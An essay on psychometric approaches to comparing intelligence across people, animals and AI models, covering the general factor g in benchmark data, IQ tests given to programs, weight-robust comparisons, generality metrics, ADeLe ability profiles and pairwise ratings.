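Human scores on intelligence tests are useful partly because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The British psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, which he called g, accounts for the correlations.

To extract such a factor, a researcher first rescales the tests so that scores vary equally on each. A computer then looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. This sum is the first principal component, which often serves as an estimate of g. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, its share of the total variation is:

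(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, their first principal component explains 5.5/10, or 55%, of the variance in scores. In human studies this share is typically 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Krakauer also reports that estimates of g from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g strongly predicts education, job performance and health.

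As in item response theory, the weights come from the data but still depend on which tests go in and who takes them.

Correlations between test scores describe a population, not a single mind. In a population of identical geniuses, everyone would score the same, so there would be no correlations and no general factor, or g. Even a large general factor does not prove that each person has a single general capacity. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that scores correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities.

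Suppose every person has 100 unrelated small skills, and each test uses 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tests share about 25 skills, which is half of what each one measures, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. In a set of ten such tests, a general factor would account for about 55% of the variation in scores, well within the range found in human test results, although nobody in this population has a general ability.

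### A general factor in AI models

Several researchers have looked for a general factor in AI models by treating the models as test takers and benchmarks as tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor accounted for almost 70%, though up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found about 66% among 591 models.

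These shares are higher than in people, but that doesn't mean the models are more general. A sample that runs from very weak to very strong test takers produces high correlations on almost any set of tests. If we gave the same school exams to children aged 6 to 16, for example, the older ones would do better in every subject. Krakauer's sample has a similar spread because newer models are better at nearly everything. To correct for this, Krakauer subtracted the score predicted from each model's release date from its actual score. The average correlation was then 0.71, and the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%.

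Size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) could predict. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. Sühr and colleagues suspect that correlations between benchmarks may reflect the amount of computation used in training, which may or may not be the same as intelligence.

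This objection is weaker than it may seem. If larger models are better at everything, size may be a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation for the scores. A correlation of 0.48 also remains after correcting for size. But corrections for date and size don't remove other influences that models share. Developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Many models on the leaderboard that Kearns used are also modified versions of a few originals, as Sühr and colleagues point out, so its thousands of entries represent far fewer independent models.

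*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor, though some tests with similar content were still correlated after accounting for it. Krakauer argues that, apart from the general factor, models' abilities trade off against each other. After subtracting the factor, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24.

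Most of this follows from the arithmetic. Krakauer's factor gives the five benchmarks almost equal weights, so subtracting it is close to subtracting each model's average. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark requires negative remainders on others. If the remainders vary equally on all five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25. The exceptions are more informative. The remainders for advanced mathematics and science were still positively correlated, as were those for school arithmetic and coding.

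Krakauer also finds that the factor is weakening as developers specialise. Its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following months. But each figure comes from only seven models, so one or two unusual models could account for much of the drop.

The weights weren't stable either. With five benchmarks, coding counted as much as the others. When Krakauer added a sixth, only nine models had results on all six, and coding had less than half the weight of the benchmarks that rely on knowledge. Changing the tests and models had changed what the "general" factor measured.

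### IQ tests given to machines

Even a test that measures g well in people can fail completely for machines. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that used key words to identify the type of question and then applied a fixed rule. It checked number series for common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by the same number each time, and searched a word list for word puzzles. Sanghi and Dowe tried it on 12 tests on which the human average is about 100.

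| Test | Program's IQ |
|---|---|
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
| A.C.E. | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| A test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |

The program averaged 96.3 over the 12 tests, but the average falls to about 83 if Eysenck's tests are counted together as one. Sanghi and Dowe also helped it by rewriting most of the questions in a form that it could read. For types of question that it couldn't handle, such as pictures, they gave it the average score from guessing, which is a quarter of a point if there are four options.

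Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to use IQ as a common scale. The program scored like an ordinary adult on most of these tests but could do almost nothing else. Its scores also differed by more than 50 points from one test to another, which would be very strange in a person.

In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to have their systems take human intelligence tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a student had already written such a program as an undergraduate project, in a quarter of a semester's work. They argue that IQ tests leave out important abilities that nearly all people share. For example, the tests don't need to check whether a person who can continue a number series can also follow a conversation and find the way home, because people can do these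 things, but a program that continues the same series may have no other ability.

An IQ test made up only of questions that machines fail would separate people from current machines without measuring the intelligence of either. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare such a test to a CAPTCHA, the distorted text websites use to keep out automated visitors. The test's makers would have to replace the questions each time the technology improved.

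Human g doesn't show which questions to choose either. Arithmetic correlates fairly weakly with g in people, and machines are good at it. Series completion correlates strongly, and the small program was good at that too. Reading distorted text presumably has almost no correlation with g, and it was hard for machines in 2012. A researcher would need a natural population of machines to work out a separate g for them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo think the idea of an "average" machine makes no sense, since people can program machines to behave in any way a computer can, including failing easy questions and solving hard ones.

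They propose using a mathematical test like the C-test instead, but report that the small program scored slightly better than people on that too. This isn't surprising, because the C-test's difficulty levels are set for a solver with no prior knowledge, and the programmer had built the common patterns into the program. Under Chollet's measure, the program would get less credit for a score that relied on those built-in patterns.

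Language models can read ordinary questions and do much more than IQ tests, so comparing them with a 960-line program is unfair. But the link between their scores and their other abilities still needs checking. Most of the invariance studies concern personality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises one in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted answers by up to 1.5 points on a five-point scale. The answers didn't group into the five traits the test is supposed to measure. A standard reliability statistic still looked good, so a test can be consistent for a group without measuring the intended trait.

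Researchers also haven't settled whether a language model is more like one person or a population, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes. The paper treats each model as an individual. The question matters because factor analysis needs meaningful differences between individuals.

Personality tests have no right answers, and a model can distort its results by agreeing with everything or choosing whatever sounds good, so the failures of these tests with models are only weak evidence about tests of ability. Exams given to both students and language models provide better evidence. The difficulty of the questions for students correlates only weakly with their difficulty for models, but questions that measured the same thing in the same way for both would have roughly the same order of difficulty.

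### Adapting a test to animals

Animals can't read questions, and most aren't motivated by marks. A tester has to demonstrate the task or train the animal to do it, present it through senses the animal has, and offer a reward the animal wants. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) therefore separates the task from the interface used to present it. Every test taker should get the same task through an interface that suits them.

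One proposal is that a fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any. Suppose people and rats have to learn the same maze, people on a screen for points and rats in a box for food. The interface adds information if the rats can smell where the food is, and hides information if the turnings differ only in colours that rats can't tell apart.

A subject may fail a test because it cannot respond in the way the test requires. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give examples of patients whose minds others had missed for this reason. People assumed that Kate Allatt was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Scott Routley could answer yes-or-no questions by imagining things while a scanner recorded his brain activity. Before anyone found these ways to communicate with them, both would have scored zero on any intelligence test.

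As a precaution, testers can also give an animal a very easy version of the task through the same interface. If it fails both versions, they have learned little about its intelligence. If it fails only the hard one, the failure is more informative, though the animal may still have lost interest.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built a prototype of a test meant for any kind of test taker, and gave the same exercises to people and to some standard learning algorithms through different interfaces. People didn't clearly do better than the algorithms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype doesn't measure intelligence properly, and suggest that its patterns were too simple and that it left out social behaviour. They are probably right, but they judged the test partly by whether it gave the ranking they expected.

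Researchers also disagree about whether animals have a general factor. Burden cites one review that finds evidence for general intelligence both within and between species, and another that considers the evidence within species weak.

### Strange intelligence and cognitive proximity

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale could adequately measure intelligence across minds as different as those of humans, animals and machines. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. People can sort and weight the many possible goals and environments in many equally reasonable ways, so one model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different number.

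Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier (a program that labels pictures) may recognise thousands of objects and then label a strawberry as a toy poodle. Critics often treat such a mistake as proof that the system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack intelligence. For the same reason, they don't think an above-average IQ score shows that a language model has the range of abilities a person with that score would have.

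Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about weights agrees with the earlier results on reversed rankings. They also say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". Researchers can measure these correlations, which depend on the systems being compared. Among language models the correlations are strong, so a single number loses much less information than their general argument suggests. Their argument is much more convincing for comparisons across people, dolphins, calculators and language models, because a high score on one task then reveals little about scores on the others.

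Dolgikh (2025), in *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents*, argues that a test can rank agents both accurately and efficiently only if the tester and the agents are cognitively similar. Dolgikh measures general intelligence by how evenly an agent succeeds across everything it can sense and respond to. Testing an agent across that whole range would take enormous effort. A short test avoids this effort only if a few results can represent many others, which Dolgikh argues requires cognitive similarity.

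The small IQ program shows why the same score can mean different things for people and machines. A few number series are an efficient test for people because we know which other abilities usually accompany skill at solving them. We don't know which abilities accompany that skill in an unfamiliar machine.

Dolgikh's conclusion still allows for tests that are accurate but inefficient, and AI systems are unusually easy to test at length. As Sühr and colleagues note, a test for a model can be many times longer than one for people, and the model can start each question afresh. A dolphin or an octopus would tire long before finishing such a test. But a long test covers only the situations its makers thought of, so it can't fully replace understanding how the system works.

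### Prediction as a defence of a common scale

A scale can be useful even if it isn't the only reasonable one. Burden argues that the point of evaluating a system is to predict how it will do outside the test. On this view, the choice of weights isn't just a matter of opinion, because two people who prefer different scales can test which one better predicts results on new tasks.

Kearns ran a test of this kind. He left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He then used the models in the bottom 80% on the missing task to work out how these capabilities related to scores on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. Estimates that treated model size as one cause of capability predicted these scores better than principal components did. Both methods described each model with five numbers, so this doesn't show that one number is enough to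 describe a model.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* used three dimensions for its main predictions, though two, or more than three, sometimes worked better. Even Ho and colleagues' single capability number did fairly well, despite its systematic errors.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that rates each question on 18 scales for how much it requires different kinds of knowledge and abilities such as reasoning. The ratings start at 0 and have no fixed upper limit. The first version covers 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). The researchers compare the ratings with a model's successes and failures to build a profile of its abilities, then use the profile to predict whether the model will solve a new question.

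In tests on 15 language models, ADeLe predicted success on individual questions better than programs trained to predict it from the questions' text, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. This is good evidence that ADeLe's scales capture something beyond the particular tests used to build the profiles. The demand ratings also don't depend on a reference population, though they do depend on the people who chose the 18 scales and wrote the rating rules. But the result supports using a profile rather than a single number, because two models with the same average could have quite different profiles, and the method would predict different results for them.

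A scale has to meet a stricter standard if it is used to compare people with machines. Suppose people who score 70 on a test complete 60% of a set of office tasks, while models that score 70 complete 30%. The score may predict well within each group, since higher-scoring people and higher-scoring models both complete more of the tasks. But a 70 means something different for each group, so an employer who used one formula for both would overestimate the models.

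Kearns and the ADeLe researchers tested their predictions only on language models, so their results don't show whether the same score means the same thing for humans, animals and machines. Sühr and colleagues doubt that comparisons between people and models carry over from one task to another. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. However, such rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, and people and language models learn from very different experience.

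## Reporting comparisons that survive a change of weights

An intelligence score depends on the choice of tasks, weights, difficulty scale and test conditions, but this doesn't make it a matter of opinion. A passenger walking forward at 1 metre a second on a train moving at 30 has a speed of 1 metre a second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Once we name the frame of reference, everyone who measures correctly gets the same speed.

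Scores are relative in the same way. In the earlier example with two tasks, system A leads system B by 0.7w − 0.3, where w is the first task's weight. "A scores higher than B" is therefore neither true nor false until someone gives w, but "A scores 0.05 higher than B when both tasks have equal weight" is true whatever weights a reader prefers.

Leike and Hutter call Legg and Hutter's score "subjective" because it depends on the reference machine, and they call AIXI a "relative theory" for the same reason. "Relative" describes the score better, because each policy has exactly one score on any given machine.

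One objection is that we still need a reason to choose one of these facts over the others, because even the alphabetical weights mentioned earlier produce definite facts. The comparison with speed also fails. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert a speed measured on board into a speed relative to the ground, but converting a total score from one set of weights to another requires the results on the separate tasks. If a company publishes only a total, its readers therefore have to accept its weights.

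The purpose of a comparison can justify a choice of weights, as when an employer weights tasks by the hours staff spend on them. The choice is much closer to subjective when someone asks which system is more intelligent in general, because there is little to check the weights against. In that case, it helps to look for comparisons that come out the same under many sets of weights.

### Dominance and its limits

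If one system dominates another, it ranks higher under every positive weighting. The ranking also survives any change in marking that still gives better results higher marks. Suppose A beats B by 90 to 80 on one test and by 41 to 40 on another. If an examiner rescaled the marks so that points near the top counted for much more, A would still lead on both tests. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 in this way across Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains.

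Dominance becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. If A has a 90% chance of beating B on each task, independently of the others, the chance that A wins on all of them is about 35% for ten tasks and 0.5% for 50. A single unlucky result can also hide dominance. A tester can treat losses within the margin of error as ties, but may then overlook a small but real weakness.

On the set of all computable environments, no policy dominates another. Leike and Hutter prove this in their Theorem 18, which states that every policy is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other policy dominates it. Suppose someone thinks that a brilliant planner dominates an agent that always presses the left button. The two must act differently at some point, or they would always earn the same rewards. Say that both press left in the first two turns, after which they have seen a red light and then a green one, and that the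 planner presses right in the third turn. Leike and Hutter's proof uses a "buddy environment", which in this case would work as follows:

- In the first two turns, it shows the red light and then the green light, whatever the agent does.
- If the agent presses left in the third turn, it gets a reward of 1 in that turn and in every later one.
- If the agent does anything else in the third turn, it gets 0 forever.

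Both agents get the same reward in the first two turns, and the button-presser gets more from then on. If each turn's reward counts for 5% less than the one before, the third and later turns carry about 90% of the total weight, so the button-presser wins by about 0.9. The planner therefore doesn't dominate the button-presser, since that would require doing at least as well in every environment. The button-presser doesn't dominate the planner either, because it does worse in a similar environment that rewards pressing right in the third turn.

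The buddy environment stores only a short history and one action, so a computer can run it even if no computer can run the policy it rewards. It also needs only a finite number of states, so the result holds for smaller sets of environments too, as Leike and Hutter point out. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but by Theorem 18 an agent that does nothing is also Pareto optimal.

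Dominance is therefore useful only on a restricted list of tasks that leaves out environments built to reward one particular agent. Someone has to choose that list, so a claim of dominance still depends on the choice of tasks, though not on their weights. The claim is more convincing if the designer fixed the list before seeing any results.

### Sensitivity reports

When neither system dominates, a tester can still report how the result changes over a range of weights. The table shows this for A and B.

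| Weight of the first task | A's lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | −0.09 to +0.12 | Undecided |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | +0.05 to +0.26 | A is ahead |

Someone who gives the first task a weight of 0.55 and someone who gives it 0.75 can agree that A is ahead. The tester only has to check the two ends of the range, because A's lead changes linearly with the weight. With more tasks, a computer can check the most extreme combinations of weights that the range allows.

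In the three-test example at the start, A leads by 0.4 in arithmetic, ties in translation and trails by 0.5 in finding a route. If each test has to count for between 20% and 50%, A's overall lead ranges from −0.17 to +0.10. It is more informative to report the condition that decides the ranking. A comes first if arithmetic has more than 1.25 times the weight of finding a route, whatever the weight of translation.

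Someone also has to choose the range of weights. A designer who has seen the results for the two tasks could pick the range from 0.5 to 0.8 and announce that A wins under all reasonable weights. Reporting the break-even weight, which is 3/7 here, makes it harder to mislead readers because they can compare it with the weight they would choose. A tester could also try thousands of random weightings and report how often A wins. If all values of w are equally likely, A wins 57% of the time, but someone has to decide how likely each value is, and that decision affects the result just as choosing a single weight does.

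A sensitivity report should also allow for noise. Suppose each system answers its own sample of 200 questions on each task. With equal weights, A's lead of 0.05 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06, so the range from 0.5 to 0.8 doesn't quite show that A is better. Bringing the margin below 0.05 would take slightly more than 300 questions per task.

### A separate measure of generality

Because two systems with equal totals can have very different response curves, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose reporting two numbers, capability and generality. They calculate both from the system's response curve, where ψ(h) is its success rate at difficulty h:

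capability Ψ = area under the curve of ψ(h)

M = area under the curve of h × ψ(h)

spread = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / spread

M is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. The table compares three systems on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 4.

| System | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 2 and nothing above | 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
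| Solves half the tasks at every level | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Solves nothing up to 2 and everything above | 2 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

All three systems have the same capability, but the one that reliably solves the easier tasks is the most general. If two systems both have infinite generality, the more capable one solves every task that the other solves, so we can rank them by capability alone.

Unlike g, this kind of generality is a property of one individual. Measuring it doesn't require a population of test takers if difficulty is derived from the tasks themselves. To compare different tests, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to 1, where 0 means success doesn't depend on difficulty.

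In one study, 496 people attempted 23 mazes, and their average generality was 0.31. About 13% had a generality below 0, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation in results, so factor analysis would have found no dominant general ability, although some individuals were very general.

The measure can also help identify narrow programs that do well on a test. On letter series from the C-test, two programs that look for arithmetic patterns had high capabilities, but they were less general than most of the 48 people. They solved some hard series with such patterns but failed simple ones with other patterns. People were also more general than macaques and six neural networks at recognising distorted pictures. But on a test of learning from rewards, machines were more general than people with similar capability.

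Generality depends heavily on the difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species. When they counted a flower as difficult if many of the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they instead measured difficulty by the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine, which works quite differently.

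Stretching the difficulty scale can reverse a comparison of generality even when the tasks stay in the same order. Suppose system X solves every task up to difficulty 3 and half the tasks from 3 to 5, while system Y solves half the tasks up to 3 and none above. X has the smaller spread, 1 compared with 1.5 for Y, so X is more general. If we square all the difficulties, the spreads become 8 for X and 4.5 for Y, so Y is more general.

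*On the Measure of a Model* recommends measuring generality instead of intelligence. It argues that claims about intelligence usually assume either a hidden property behind the results or a fixed list of tasks that represents intelligence, and that we can find out how widely a system succeeds without assuming either. Dropping the hidden property is an improvement, because people are then less likely to think a high average explains why the system does well.

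The paper defines generality as average performance over a task distribution Q, which is just an aggregate score. In its thought experiment, an engineer who designs a robot for handball and badminton fails when the robot has to play polo, while an engineer who designs one for all three sports succeeds. The second engineer does better only because Q includes polo. Without polo in Q, both engineers would have prepared for the same two sports.

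The paper also credits its formula for spread to Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, but their formula is different. The paper's version is based on how far successes lie from their average difficulty. It gives a generality of 1.22 to a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2, but only 0.43 to one that solves everything up to 4, although the second system solves everything the first does and more. A specialist that solves only tasks between 3.5 and 4 gets 9.8. The original formula avoids these results.

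### Profiles on rated scales

A tester can avoid weighing abilities against each other by reporting them separately. ADeLe, the method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, does this with 18 scales. A written guide describes the levels of each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 and above, and gives three example questions for each level. GPT-4o uses this guide to rate every test question. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a level for each, and GPT-4o's ratings were close to theirs.

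A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it solves half the questions, counting only questions that don't make a higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, and it solved 62% of the questions used to estimate this. If a tester included the hardest of those questions 500 times each, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

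This makes the estimate much less sensitive to the mix of difficulties than an ordinary score. It could still change if the questions at a level were replaced. It also depends on an assumption about tasks beyond the test. The researchers assumed that success falls to zero at level 20, and gave this assumption half the weight when fitting each curve.

Profiles can explain why the same model gets very different scores on tests that supposedly measure the same ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026) discusses a small DeepSeek model that scored 90.5% on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another. On the paper's scales for three kinds of reasoning, the model's abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical question in the first benchmark requires levels of 0 to 2, while one in the second requires about 4 and sometimes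 5.

The researchers also found that benchmarks often measure something other than what their makers claim. One medical calculation benchmark, for example, mostly tested whether a model could find the relevant details in the text. None of the 20 benchmarks covered a wide range of demands on the abilities it was meant to measure while keeping other demands low.

For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a small program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would solve it. They then checked how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model solved than to one it failed. On average, this happened 84% of the time for questions from familiar tasks, 81% for new tasks and 75% for new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks.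 Predictions based only on a model's average accuracy can't do better than 50% on this measure, because they give every question the same chance of success.

People still have to choose the scales and levels, and the researchers acknowledge that there is "no ground truth in the levels". Readers can weight the 18 abilities as they like. Someone choosing one model will need weights unless one scores at least as high as the others on every scale that matters.

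### Pairwise comparison

Testers can also do without a scale of difficulty and compare two systems' answers directly. A judge sees both answers to the same question and picks the better one. A formula borrowed from chess then turns many such results into ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If A's Elo rating is 100 points higher than B's, A should beat B about 64% of the time. Elo ratings work even if nobody knows how hard the questions are or what a perfect answer would look like, and they have no maximum score for strong systems to reach.

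But a single rating can't represent results that go round in a circle. Suppose three systems take three tasks, with these results:

| Task | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If system A beats B on two tasks out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, each system wins half its comparisons and all three tie. Adding an identical copy of C to the pool lowers A's win rate to 44% and raises B's to 56%. B now ranks above A, although A still beats B on two of the three tasks. This matters for AI models because developers often release several close variants of the same model.

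Pairwise comparison still depends on the choice of opponents, questions and judges. *On the Measure of a Model* finds that a model with a higher score on the ARC puzzles doesn't necessarily rank higher on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. People may prefer an answer because it is friendly or well laid out. Measuring that preference is reasonable, but it would be strange to define intelligence by it.

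### Naming the evaluator

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, propose that any claim of intelligence should name the evaluator and the abilities in question. They borrow the idea from the theory of random numbers. A coin toss is random enough for someone guessing by eye, but not for someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how the coin will land. Similarly, they argue, a system is only intelligent enough to satisfy a particular kind of evaluator.

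In their definition, an evaluator puts a series of questions to a system and then accepts or rejects it as the real thing. The evaluator can tell the system from the ideal if:

|chance of accepting the system − chance of accepting the ideal| > ε

Suppose the tolerance ε is 0.05, and an evaluator accepts ideal translations 95% of the time and a model's translations 92% of the time. The difference of 0.03 is within the tolerance, so the model passes. A better evaluator that asks about idioms might accept the model's translations only 60% of the time, and the model would then fail. Murty and colleagues apply the full definition to the training method, which must, with high probability, produce models that pass for a whole set of abilities.

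They also give both sides separate examples of each ability to learn from. This rules out supporting a claim of intelligence by having a trained model judge its own answers, a common practice, because the judge would share the model's mistakes. They recommend that developers who put more resources into a model also put more into its evaluation.

The definition makes the observer's choices explicit, but somebody still has to choose the evaluator, the abilities, the tolerance and the ideal. The definition also tests whether a system matches an ideal, so it doesn't directly rank two systems. If the ideal is human chess, an evaluator could reject a chess engine for playing too well.

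### How to judge a published claim

Suppose a company announces that its system A is more intelligent than system B. A reader can check the claim in six steps:

1. Find the tasks, weights and test conditions, and who chose them. If the company hasn't published these, nobody can check the claim.
2. Look at the results for each task. If A does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one, the ranking doesn't depend on the weights.
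3. If B does better on some tasks, work out how far the weights would have to change to put B first, and whether someone with sensible priorities might choose those weights.
4. Compare A's lead with the margin of error, and check that both systems had the same time, tools and number of attempts. Look for leaked questions and wrong answer keys too.
5. If A and B are very different, such as a person and a language model, look for evidence of measurement invariance, or at least that equal scores predict equal success on other tasks.
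6. Rewrite the claim so that it includes the conditions it depends on, such as "A does better than B on these 12 tests if coding counts for at least 30%". If the company wants to claim more than this, it needs to explain why those tests and weights represent intelligence in general.
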